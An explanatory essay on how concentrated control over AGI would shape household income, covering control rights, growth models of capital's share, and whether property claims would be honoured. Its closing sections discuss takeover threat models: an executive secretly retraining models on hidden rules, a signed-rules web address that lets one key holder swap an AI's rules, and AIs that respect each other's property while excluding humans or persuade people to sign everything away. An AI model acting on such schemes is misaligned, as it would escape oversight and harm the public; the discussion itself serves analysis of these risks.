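# Economic consequences of concentrated control over AGI

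## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do for pay. If companies build it and it costs less than a salary, most households could lose the income they now live on and depend instead on what they own or what others choose to give them. Control over AGI is the effective power to decide what the systems do, who may use them and on what terms. A controller is whoever holds that power, such as a founder, a board, a government or a committee. According to one argument about the economics of AGI, after this loss of income a household's position would depend more on the controllers' decisions than on the returns on its savings.

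The popular form of the argument is blunter. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk, in a 2026 interview with *The Economist*, predicted that AI and robotics would make goods and services so abundant by 2036 that money would become irrelevant. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla appeared to agree, though with a warning. A few weeks earlier, Axios' *First look* (2026) had covered an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development. The essay's list of dangers included mass job loss and concentrated AI power, in countries as well as companies. The two worries are connected because if money no longer determines who gets what, something else has to.

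### Who gets the income and who decides

The word "capital" causes confusion in this debate. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the essayist L Rudolf L (2024) uses it for factories, data centres and software, and also for the money that can pay for them. This broad sense is convenient because a household with shares in a data-centre company has a claim on machines, even if it doesn't think of itself as owning any.

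The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, gives rough historical figures of 60 per cent for wages and 30 to 40 per cent for the owners of machines, land and companies. Machines that replace workers cheaply enough could push the capital share much higher. But the capital share is a total, so it doesn't show which owners receive the income, how much of the profit reaches them or who decides this.

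In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, a paper on the theory of the firm, Grossman and Hart (1986) started from the fact that writing a contract for everything that might happen to an asset costs too much. They used the term "residual right of control" for the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open, and they defined ownership as the purchase of that power. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, and then news arrives that makes a further print run profitable. The contract doesn't cover further runs, so the decision belongs to the printer, who owns the press. He may well agree to the run, but he can charge more for it because he can refuse.

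A cash-flow right is a claim to part of an asset's income, such as a dividend. A control right is the right to decide how to use the asset wherever law and contract leave the matter open. Grossman and Hart distinguished control rights from the method of payment, since a firm can pay a worker by the piece or by salary, whoever owns the machines. The owner of a corner shop has both cash-flow and control rights, but shareholders often don't. In *The One Share – One Vote Debate*, a review of the theory of shareholder voting, the standard model of this split is a company whose voting and non-voting shares earn the same dividends.

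Suppose a company that sells AGI services has a billion shares. The founder holds 100 million voting shares, and the public holds 900 million non-voting shares. The company earns $10 billion and the board pays out 40 per cent of it, or $4 a share. A teacher with 1,000 non-voting shares receives $4,000, the same as the founder receives on every 1,000 of hers. The founder has a tenth of the cash-flow rights and all of the shareholders' control rights. Next year, within whatever company law allows, the founder can stop the dividend, refuse to serve a country, or give half the computers to a project that earns nothing, and the teacher can only sell her shares or complain.

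Equal dividends can also be worth less than they look. Grossman and Hart describe a manager who raises money from outside investors and keeps control of the project. He may be able to divert the benefits to himself through choices that no contract covers, and investors who foresee this may hold back their money unless he hands over some control. The founder in the example could divert benefits to herself in the same way by selling AGI services at a low price to another firm she owns.

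I draw two inferences about AGI from this theory, which is about firms and their suppliers. The first is that far more of the decisions fall to whoever holds the residual right, because nobody could list in advance the uses of a system that can do any cognitive work, as they could for a printing press. The second concerns who should have control. In Grossman and Hart's model, it should go to the party whose own effort and investment matter most. They applied this to insurance, where the valuable asset is the list of clients. Agents who own their lists bring in about 65 per cent of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where renewals depend on the agent's work, and about 12 per cent in life insurance, where renewals depend on it much less. People whose work no longer adds anything could not use this argument to claim a say in how AGI is run, and would need a different one, such as one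 based on citizenship.

### Three versions of the claim

People who think control over AGI will matter more than money may mean any of three things.

The savings version of the claim is personal advice that saving money now to live on after AGI is a weak strategy compared with a household's other uses of the money or time.

The distribution version of the claim is that AGI's controllers decide how income is divided among all households, through what they pay out, which commitments they honour and what they let governments tax.

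In the use version of the claim, controllers decide what the systems are used for, including which diseases they work on, whose army they equip and which candidates they advise. People cannot use their savings to buy a say in any of these decisions.

Either the savings version or the use version can be true without the other. Universal plenty could make saving pointless even without concentrated control. If a dictator with a monopoly on AGI honoured every share certificate, which might happen, savers would do well but the use version would still be true. Evidence against one version is also not necessarily evidence against the other. A high expected return on shares, for example, counts against the savings version but has almost no bearing on the use version.

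### From "money won't matter" to who controls the AIs

L Rudolf L wrote his December 2024 essay to argue against the slogan that money won't matter after AGI. He assumes AI can do nearly all paid tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, which requires capable robots.

L Rudolf L first argues that money today is surprisingly bad at buying results, because top talent is rare, hard for outsiders to judge and often unwilling to be bought. An AI that does research can run in as many copies as the buyer has chips for, and it has no artistic vision to protect, so he expects money to buy results better than ever. People would also lose leverage, because strikes and mutinies only threaten a state that needs workers and soldiers. Unknown founders would stop beating rich incumbents, because the incumbents could buy the same superhuman labour in any quantity. He doesn't expect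 politics to reduce inequality either, and cites *The Great Leveler*, a history that traces the large reductions of the past to total war, revolution, state collapse and plague. He concludes that people's relative positions in society would become fixed around the time AGI arrives.

An earlier essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, *Machine intelligence and capital*, contains the same idea in its simplest form, which is that by default, whoever controls resources at one moment controls what they produce at the next. Christiano called this model naïve and, for the world so far, empirically untenable, but he thought there was a good chance that AI would change that.

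The title of L Rudolf L's essay emphasizes capital, but its conclusions about ordinary people depend on control. His best case is a richer and more static Norway, with AI in place of oil, where everyone lives well. People there live on what the state passes on to them, regardless of their savings. If things keep improving for most people, he writes, it will be through the "benevolence of the state (or the AI plutocrats)". His point about buying talent also implies control, since he writes that AIs are for hire within the bounds of their safety training, and somebody sets those bounds. *The Intelligence Curse*, the longer series that absorbed the essay, makes this explicit by listing control over AI beside capital and resources among the things that will come to matter far more than people do.

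Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, answered in a comment below the essay. People such as himself, he wrote, do not mean that money will vanish. They mean that saving it to spend after AGI is a bad strategy. He gave three groups of reasons:

1. The economy after AGI might not use money. It might be a command economy, in which a central authority allocates goods. (OpenAI had itself warned investors that money's role after AGI was hard to know.)
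2. Even if money survives, wealth before AGI may convert badly into wealth after it. Humans might lose control of the systems. The people who control them might build in values that redistribute wealth, perhaps towards equality and perhaps towards those in the good graces of the AGI project's leaders. Or a war might come, between the United States and China or with terrorists who have AI-made bioweapons, and the saver might not live through it.
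3. Even if savings convert one for one, they will probably do the saver less good. Private wants will be cheap to satisfy, so the second half of a fortune adds little to the first. For political or altruistic aims, the saver will be competing with something like $100 trillion that everybody else also kept, whereas only billions now go into influencing how AGI turns out.

Only some items on this list concern control. A war or abundant, cheap goods would weaken the case for saving no matter who controlled AGI, so the savings version of the claim can be true without supporting the other two.

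L Rudolf L replied that the conclusion was likely correct, though not obvious, and that he had never meant to defend saving as a strategy. He thought a command economy was less likely than Kokotajlo did. He also thought a bystander should put building social connections above building up money. His reply resolved most of the apparent disagreement about savings.

One commenter objected that if a longer life is for sale, twice the wealth could be worth nearly twice as much, and Kokotajlo granted this unless governments guarantee lifespan as a right. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* also gives a reason to save. In its model, households expect AI to move income from wages to capital, so each saves heavily to secure a larger share. A critic replied that important results depend on treating AI as a general rise in productivity instead of as extra workers or machines. The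 blogger Scott Alexander takes a more modest position in *Open Thread 415*. He thinks it makes sense to have enough to get through the transition, and perhaps to be an oligarch if possible, but that going from six figures to eight buys little besides pride. That seems about right for the savings version of the claim, which is plausible about a second million but reckless as advice to someone with no savings.

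Alexander's longer reply to the essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, moved the discussion towards distribution. He listed eight reasons to doubt that the ranking of wealth would freeze permanently, several of them science-fictional. He rated it "pretty likely" that governments would step in. Voters who tolerate rich founders while the economy needs them may be less patient with immortal plutocrats who no longer work, and a wealth tax that held returns on fortunes below the growth rate would in time wear the fortunes away. But a democratic government can only do this if it is still in charge, so his hope for equality depends on who has the right to control AI. Alexander therefore wanted someone to check whether the documents that instruct AI models tell them to side with their maker or with the state if the two conflict.

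The best-known statement of the use version is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In its "slowdown" ending, the leading American AI projects merge under an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. By 2029, foreign aid and a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, have helped to end poverty. People with the right AI investments have become far richer than everyone else, but even the tycoons rank "below the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

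The scenario's 2028 election illustrates the ranking. The AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee decides who gets its help. The committee gives both major parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly for fear of whistleblowers, and no donor can buy more. Ordinary people later have a superintelligent adviser on their phones, which tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The scenario leaves open whether the committee eventually returns its power to elected bodies.

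This is a story, and by its own account it makes optimistic technical assumptions, so it can show that the use version is coherent but not that it is likely. It also fits poorly with the savings version, because the people in it who bought the right shares became very rich. Kokotajlo's broader worry, according to the summary of a September 2025 interview with him by the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, is that a handful of superintelligent systems would effectively control robot armies and the information people see, and that everything would depend on those systems' values.

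L Rudolf L's scenario and *AI 2027* differ in whether AGI is for sale. In his, anyone who can pay for the chips gets the AI equivalent of a star researcher. In *AI 2027*, a committee controls the most capable systems, and money can't buy access to them. Grossman and Hart's printer example is a useful check on both scenarios because it shows that control rights can be traded. Once it is clear what is at stake, an owner will often give way for a payment. The use version of the claim therefore needs a reason why controllers would refuse the payment. They might already have everything money can buy, or the buyer might want power over them, which they wouldn't sell at any price. Neither reason would hold for long if many sellers of AGI were competing.

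### Where saving ends and control begins

A single accounting formula can express both the savings and distribution versions of the claim. The formula is illustrative and does not come from a published model.

**Expected household income = p × d × s × profit + T**

Here *profit* is what AGI companies earn in a year after tax, *s* is the share of those companies that the household owns, *d* is the fraction of profit they pay out, and *p* is the probability that the household's claim is honoured. *T* is transfers, such as a UBI. Saving and investment returns affect *s*, while those who control AGI influence *p*, *d* and *T*.

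If a country has 130 million households and its AGI companies earn $20 trillion in profit, a household that owns five billionths of those companies, somewhat less than an equal split would give it, has a $100,000 share of the profit. With an 80 per cent chance that the claim holds, and if the companies pay out half their profit, the household can expect $40,000 from its shares. A $20,000 transfer brings the total to $60,000.

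| Case | p | d | s (billionths) | T | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Household doubles its stake | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Controllers cut the payout | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 | $20,000 | $36,000 |
| No shares | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| No shares, transfer tripled | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

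A household that doubles its stake but then receives the lower payout ends up with much less income than it started with. It would need five times its original stake to offset the cut through saving alone. For a household with no shares, *T* is its entire income.

The numbers are invented, and the formula alone does not favour control, since doubling *s* exactly offsets halving *p* or *d*. The comparison depends on how far each of them could really move and who could stop it. Two differences stand out. A household can spread its savings over many companies, but this does not help if one government or committee sets *p* for all of them, and *T* reaches people who own nothing.

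The cut to *d* in the table hurts shareholders only if they never get the money because the controllers spend it on their own ends. When an ordinary company keeps its profit, the share price tends to rise and the holder can sell, so the holder loses little from a low dividend this year. Transfers must also be funded. If the state tripled *T* by taxing the AGI companies a further $5.2 trillion, the household with five billionths would expect about $30,000 from its shares instead of $40,000, but its expected total would rise to about $90,000.

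The formula has no term for the use version because all its quantities are in dollars. If the controllers will not sell campaign advice, a household with an income of $100,000 gets no more of it than one with an income of $20,000.

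## Growth models: what owning capital would earn after full automation

A household's stake in AGI companies would matter most if capital took nearly all of national income and went on earning high returns. The fullest case that this would happen is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025 by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. They argue that unless governments step in, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when AI and robots take over production, or to their heirs.

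Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow through the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

### Why more machines have raised wages so far

A carpenter gains less from a third hammer than from the first or second. Similarly, as owners accumulate capital, each unit earns less and the workers who use it become more valuable. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to well owners in a desert. Anyone who digs another well sells more water, but if they all dig until water is plentiful, the price falls by more than the quantity rises and together they earn less than before.

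The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily machines replace workers in production. Economists often use a production function that holds it constant:

**Y = A[aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and *a* sets the weight of capital. If capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, capital's share of income is *a*K^ρ divided by the sum in the square brackets.

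Suppose K, L and A all equal 1 and *a* is one third, so that capital starts with a third of income. Capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and K^ρ is 0.1, so the capital share falls to 0.033/(0.033 + 0.667), or about 5 per cent. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and K^ρ is 3.16, so the share rises to 1.05/(1.05 + 0.67), or about 61 per cent. If σ is 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the share stays at a third.

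| | Start | Ten times the capital, σ = 0.5 | Ten times the capital, σ = 1 | Ten times the capital, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 |
| Capital share | 33% | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| Total wages | 0.67 | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| Total income of capital | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Return per unit of capital | 0.33 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in the owners' capital cuts their income to a fifth of what it was. With an elasticity of 2, the same increase raises their income more than fivefold. Wages rise in every case in this example, but workers' share of total income falls when the elasticity is above 1.

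Past evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this robustly for the United States. They also note that inventors have mostly worked on saving labour, which makes sense if labour is the scarce input. The capital share has risen lately, to as much as 44 per cent in American business outside farming, but this is not necessarily an early sign of automation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise comes from housing and markups, meaning prices above cost, rather than from productive machines.

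### What full automation changes

Full automation means that machines can do all work, so human labour no longer limits production. Trammell and Patel assume capable robots as well as AI. People might still work, and might even earn high wages. But robots that build and run other robots don't face a labour shortage, so capital can keep accumulating without losing most of its value. With σ at 2, the capital share in the example reaches 83 per cent after a hundredfold increase in capital and 94 per cent after a thousandfold one.

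*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches the same limit with a different model. It separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, without which growth stalls, from "supplementary" work, such as arts and crafts, which can stay fixed while the economy grows. Computers, which Restrepo assumes can also control machinery, eventually do all the bottleneck work. From then on, the contributions of people and computing power to output add together rather than multiply, so a worker who can do the work of ten chips earns at most what ten chips cost to rent. Average wages end up higher than before AGI, but they stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

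This could take decades on Restrepo's own figures. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and the computing equivalent of one person at between 10^15 and 10^18. With eight billion people, his ceiling on the labour share drops below 1 per cent only when capacity reaches roughly a million to a billion times today's level. Capacity has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace the required growth would take about 35 to 55 years. AGI might speed this up a great deal, but most people alive when it arrives would still spend years in an economy that had not reached the models' end point.

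### How small differences in saving and returns compound

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth (corrected from the 0.83 they first published). If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

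People own different mixes of assets, though. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, usually their own home, and an ordinary house is no use for automated production. The land under it isn't especially scarce either, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Company shares are better placed to gain from automation, but the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded stock, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the bottom half owns 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for public stock at well over 0.9.

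If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level, perhaps 0.95. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep growing because the rich will probably save at a higher rate and earn higher returns. If two families each started with $100,000 and reinvested everything, one earning 20 per cent a year after inflation and the other 15 per cent, the gap between them would widen every year.

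| Years | Family earning 20% | Family earning 15% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $619,000 | $405,000 | 1.5 |
| 50 | $910 million | $108 million | 8.4 |
| 100 | $8.3 trillion | $117 billion | 70 |

The same gap opens if both families earn 20 per cent and one of them spends a quarter of its return each year. After 50 years, the family that spends has $108 million, but its share of the two families' combined wealth has fallen from a half to about a tenth. In the old economy, the richer family's extra capital would have narrowed the gap by pushing down returns and pushing up the other family's wages, but this no longer happens after full automation. A third family that started with nothing and has no wages to save still has nothing.

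The rich would earn more because some investments have fixed costs that are only worth paying on large sums, and because new companies often grow fastest before they list on a stock exchange, when most people can't buy in. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Trammell and Patel attribute this increase mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders can't value. A large investor can send experts to examine a secret process, but publishing the details for small investors would give the secret away.

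Trammell has since softened this part of the argument. In their 2026 conversation, he told Patel that private companies account for well under 20 per cent of the market value of American companies, excluding the smallest. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon, and guessed that access for small investors would keep improving. The five-point gap in the table is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. Differences in saving would produce the same kind of divergence even if returns were equal.

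New founders have also tended to break up the dominance of old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when entrepreneurs are software that people can own and leave to their children. An heir who squanders the family money could never earn it back. They conclude that those who start richest, save most and take the amount of risk that maximizes long-run growth will end up owning the world. They advise anyone who cares about their place in the wealth ranking to accumulate capital early and invest very boldly, while admitting that most who try this will go bust. Because this advice is about rank, it doesn't conflict with Kokotajlo's point that the second half of a fortune would buy its owner little.

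### What happens to countries with little capital

Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods could make their workers much more productive. Full automation would remove this advantage. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it starts with. Mineral wealth wouldn't help much for a long time, since natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income and foreigners own much of those in poor countries.

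The damage could begin well before full automation. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) models a poor country that depends on exporting labour-intensive goods to rich ones. It uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which capital's share of income is a constant, and represents automation as an increase in that constant.

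Suppose the world has two units of capital per worker and automation raises the capital share from a third to a half. World output rises by 12 per cent, but wages fall by 16 per cent, and so does the income of a country that earns only wages. Within a single country, the winners could compensate the losers through taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no world government exists to do this across borders.

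Wages can also recover in their model. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it until the return falls back to its old level. By then, wages in the example are 42 per cent higher than before automation. The recovery can fail if the gains go to the owners of land or another resource in fixed supply. If machines replace workers perfectly, all the long-run gains go to the owners of natural resources. Trammell and Patel also expect everything to go to resource owners eventually, but only when solar panels and robot factories have filled the world. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that poor countries' convergence with rich ones could be "arrested, perhaps even reversed".

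Trammell told Patel that, for such countries, he would prioritise buying shares in a broad range of the world's companies now, through a state fund or subsidies to citizens, without giving up on training. A country that did this would be saving for AGI on a national scale, but it would rely on foreign companies and courts to honour its shares.

### Does labour's share fall all the way to zero?

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but argues that a rising share need not reach 100 per cent. People stop adding machines when the next one would earn less than the return they require. If that point comes, capital might end up with 60 or 70 per cent of income and labour with the rest.

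Owners might require a high return on new machines. Savers want perhaps 3 per cent a year in return for delaying spending, and AI hardware can lose 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete. A new machine would then have to earn 33 per cent a year, no matter how many machines already existed.

In the production function above, with σ at 2 and a unit of capital costing one unit of output, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates but never goes below A/9, which is 11 per cent at the starting level of technology. If technology doubles, capital grows to about 17 times its original amount and stops, at which point it receives 67 per cent of income. If technology triples, the return never falls below 33.3 per cent, and capital grows forever. In this example, the zero-labour outcome lies beyond a threshold that technology will eventually cross if it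 keeps improving, whereas Albrecht calls that outcome a knife-edge.

The 33 per cent figure leaves out an upside of obsolescence. A chip loses value because next year's chip does the same work for less money. If the price falls by 25 per cent a year, a $100 chip must earn $33 in its first year, while an equally powerful chip bought a year later costs $75 and needs to earn only about $25. Because the required earnings keep falling, endless accumulation is easier than Albrecht suggests.

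Albrecht is more convincing about the decades before any limit is reached. Suppose everyone earned the same wage and profits followed today's ownership of public stock. The poorer half of households would get about 34 per cent of national income with the capital share at a third, 16 per cent with it at 70 per cent, and 1 per cent with it at 100 per cent. Actual wages are unequal, so the first two figures are too high, but the gap between 16 and 1 per cent is large enough to matter. At a capital share of 70 per cent, most people would still live mainly on wages, and Albrecht argues that a tax on capital would hurt them by shrinking the stock of machines they work with.

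Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit, which Albrecht questions, so Restrepo's model doesn't settle the disagreement. But it does correct Albrecht's claim that labour would be worthless if machines could replace it perfectly, because a worker would still earn what the equivalent computing power costs.

### Abundance and the demand for human work

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that if AI can do every job, everyone can have everything, so it hardly matters who owns the robots.

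But an economy that can produce enough for everyone may not distribute it to everyone. A person with no wages and no shares would have nothing to offer the robots' owners. The blogger Zvi argues in *Dos Capital* that people without capital would starve unless somebody chose to give them something, although a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone in great comfort.

Thompson's case is better for people with modest savings. Trammell told Patel that if machines become productive enough to replace much of the workforce, interest rates will be high or machine-made goods will get rapidly cheaper, so small savings will buy a lot. This is another reason the savings version of the claim is bad advice for people who have saved nothing.

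Thompson also expects people to keep wanting things from other people. In 1810, 81 per cent of American workers farmed, and 200 years later about 1 per cent did. Workers moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have described, and he thinks this will happen again in art, courtship and podcasting.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, makes this argument more precisely. He cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than 75 per cent of past shifts between sectors to people becoming richer and wanting different things. He expects AI to push spending towards "relational" work, such as teaching, nursing and hospitality, where the human is part of what the customer is buying. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Making a print exclusive raised its value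 by 44 per cent if a person had made it and by 21 per cent if AI had. One experiment with prints is weak evidence about nursing. Imas also accepts that labour's total share of income may shrink, and argues only that it won't go to zero.

Trammell showed how strong the argument could be in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He wrote down a consumer's satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and human services, L:

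**u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)**

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so this consumer could do without human services entirely. But if L stays at 1 while K grows, labour's share of spending rises from 9 per cent when K is 1 to 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. By then, another machine-made good is worth almost nothing to the consumer, so nearly all the money goes to human services, which are still scarce.

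Trammell nevertheless thinks the labour share will probably fall towards zero, because his formula has a fixed list of machine-made goods and the real list keeps growing. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and eventually spend everything on singers. Instead, their descendants bought cars and phones. Similarly, original Coca-Cola fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as other companies invented new drinks.

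Human services also take up the customer's time, so people will skip even a free play if something far better is on at home. Some rich people compete over the size of their fortunes, so they keep buying machines long after their other wants are met. In principle, one such person with enough capital could drive the capital share to 100 per cent.

Recent history somewhat supports Trammell's view. He cites work by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share of income still fell as the country grew richer because new uses for capital outweighed the change in tastes. In an exchange with Imas, Trammell added that today's billionaires don't show how people would spend in a much richer society, just as a rich medieval Englishman's budget wouldn't predict an ordinary American's. But the fifty years of data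 can't settle the question, because machines still needed workers throughout that period. Imas also told Patel that nobody has measured how much customers would pay to keep a human in most jobs.

The answer affects owners as well as workers. If every robot can build a hundred more in a year, Trammell told Patel, the interest rate measured in robots is 10,000 per cent. But if the price of robots falls almost as fast, their owner can buy hardly any more human services than before. In that world, people who sell their own time would do well. If most people's time were in demand, most households would depend less on their savings and on the controllers of AGI. But according to Forethought's essay, a few star entertainers could keep the labour share high while everyone else's wages shrank as a fraction of the economy.

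### The models assume that owners get paid

All these models assume that whoever owns a machine receives what it earns. In the income formula from the previous section, *p*, the chance that a claim is honoured, is always 1, and any profit a company keeps continues to earn returns for its shareholders. Zvi's list of Trammell and Patel's unstated assumptions includes humans remaining the main owners of capital and the law honouring private property indefinitely, at any scale. The models can be used to calculate what a household's shares would earn if the controllers of AGI respected its ownership, but not whether they would respect it, so the models provide no evidence against the distribution version of the claim.

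These models also treat the owner and the decision-maker as the same person, which leaves out companies like the one in the earlier founder-and-teacher example. Patel observed that Mark Zuckerberg, as Meta's controlling shareholder, could have Meta pay out its wealth as dividends but would rather it built data centres.

Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership of capital, not just income, because this would also spread what they call "real power". They accept that a flat tax on consumption, paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would share out income even as ownership of capital became completely concentrated. If spreading power were not a goal, they write, the state might as well own all the capital and divide the proceeds equally.

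## Arguments about property: whether owners' claims would be honoured

A shareholder whose company withholds a dividend it owes can sue, and if the company ignores the judgment, the state can seize its assets. The growth models assume this kind of enforcement still works after AGI. It might not if the company, or the AI itself, became stronger than the state.

The essay *On Owning Galaxies* disputes the belief that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies, which it attributes to Patel, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and perhaps Scott Alexander. It argues that property rights are entries in government databases that last only while somebody with enough force upholds them. The Aztecs, for example, were rich, but the Spanish were militarily stronger and took their gold. Similarly, the essay argues, a chief executive who had made a superhuman AI loyal to himself would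 be unlikely to step down because the board had the legal right to remove him. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes Ben Thompson, who also finds it odd to expect the property law of 2025 to govern superhuman AI.

Property can be respected without police. One commenter cited the biologist John Maynard Smith, who studied why animals respect each other's territory. Suppose two animals want a prize worth 10 points. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser is injured and loses 20 points. If both follow the rule "fight if you got here first, otherwise leave", they never fight and average 5 points each. Against rule-followers, an animal that always fights gains 10 when it arrives first but loses 5 on average when it arrives second. It averages only 2.5, so the rule survives. If the injury takes away only 2 points, the animal that always fights averages 7, and the rule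 breaks down.

These numbers are illustrative, but they show that if owners can't deter theft themselves, any argument that their property would be safe after AGI has to identify something else that would deter it. What that could be depends on whether the AI obeys a few people or nobody.

### AI that obeys a few people

Replying in the comments, Alexander agreed that if AI obeyed no one, nobody would get anything. He also thought developers had little reason to build an AI that would redistribute all wealth for the good of humanity. But he saw a strong possibility that future AI would follow its developer's published rules in the spirit the company intended. OpenAI, for example, publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec and trains its models to follow them.

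Alexander expects the rules for a superhuman system to resemble instructions to a good remote worker. They would require the system to serve users well, obey national law, avoid embarrassing the company and defer to some corporate board that can change the rules in certain circumstances. He expects the government to gain a role in this arrangement once officials understand the military stakes.

A chief executive who wanted personal command would then have two options. He could write his supremacy into a public document, but staff, shareholders and officials would object. Or he could publish one set of rules and secretly train the models on another, which Alexander considered very hard. He would have to replace the alignment team, which trains models to pursue the goals their makers intend, with people who were both loyal and extremely competent. The new team would have to retrain every important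 model, probably over months, without anyone alerting the government. Alexander doubted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had that much control over his staff, saying that the last two or three alignment teams there had criticised Altman, quit and founded competitors.

Alexander thinks existing law and money could carry over if nobody seizes control. He reasons that the people in charge would be rich and have a stake in the present order, and that nobody would have time to organise a revolution.

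Other commenters were less reassured. One pointed out that Stalin took over the Soviet state largely by appointing loyal people to key positions, and that an executive could do the same without having to keep the plan secret from the whole company. Alexander answered that Stalin had most of his critics killed and faced no stronger authority. Another commenter imagined an AI whose instructions define "the rules" as the latest version posted at a certain web address and signed with the company's cryptographic key. Anyone who held the key and could edit the page could replace the rules at the last moment, after a series of steps that had each looked harmless.

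The trick matters because Alexander's safeguard relies on the number of people who must cooperate to change the rules. Even if the document is public and the staff are honest, the safeguard fails if one person can push through an update. It also weakens if AI systems take over training other AI systems, because fewer employees could then refuse. Alexander considered such routes but thought they required implausible assumptions about who has which permissions. Outsiders can't check those permissions by reading the published rules.

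His argument also depends on competition and timing. He says a seizure would work only if one company were so far ahead that all other companies and countries together couldn't stop it. He also expects superintelligence to arrive so soon after AI can match a good remote worker that nobody could redesign the rules in between. Such a short gap would hinder anyone plotting a seizure, but it would also give courts and legislators little time to notice the plot.

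Even if all these assumptions hold, they protect only against a takeover by one person. A commenter asked whether it would be equally hard for the company as a whole to align its AI to its own interests at everyone else's expense. In that case the staff and the largest shareholders might be among the winners and have less reason to object. Alexander partly conceded the point in later replies. He wrote that an executive would need the cooperation of at least a fraction of the existing system, such as the business and government leaders on the committee in *AI 2027*. Once enough of them were involved, they might keep money for the same reasons people keep it now. This is a reason to expect that claims held by people whose help the controllers need would survive, but a much weaker reason to expect the same for a teacher with 1,000 non-voting shares.

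Small shareholders might still benefit. One participant described a scenario in which a company's board decides it is responsible for a superhuman AI and divides control of it by shareholding. Doing so would be close to the directors' legal duty, and the shareholders would have elected them. If the directors divided control among themselves by shareholding, it might seem unfair to exclude other shareholders. The participant gave this outcome a probability of only about 1 or 2 per cent, and gave more than 90 per cent to outcomes in which the AI ignores property rights. A critic in the same exchange thought that people conspiring to take over the world would more naturally divide control equally. A split by shareholding could give the most to investors who had no part in the plot.

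### AI that obeys nobody

The same essay presents a thought experiment in which the reader is a superintelligence that can either keep the universe or hand it to the less intelligent species that built it and might later replace it. Having many such systems wouldn't necessarily help people. The AIs might recognise one another's property to avoid war, as countries do, without including humans in the agreement. Even an AI that formally respected contracts could probably persuade people to sign everything away.

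The fullest reply is *The case for AI property rights* by Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He proposes giving AIs with lasting goals the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts. These AIs would then have something to lose if the property system collapsed, even if human labour had become worthless and people lived entirely on rents and dividends.

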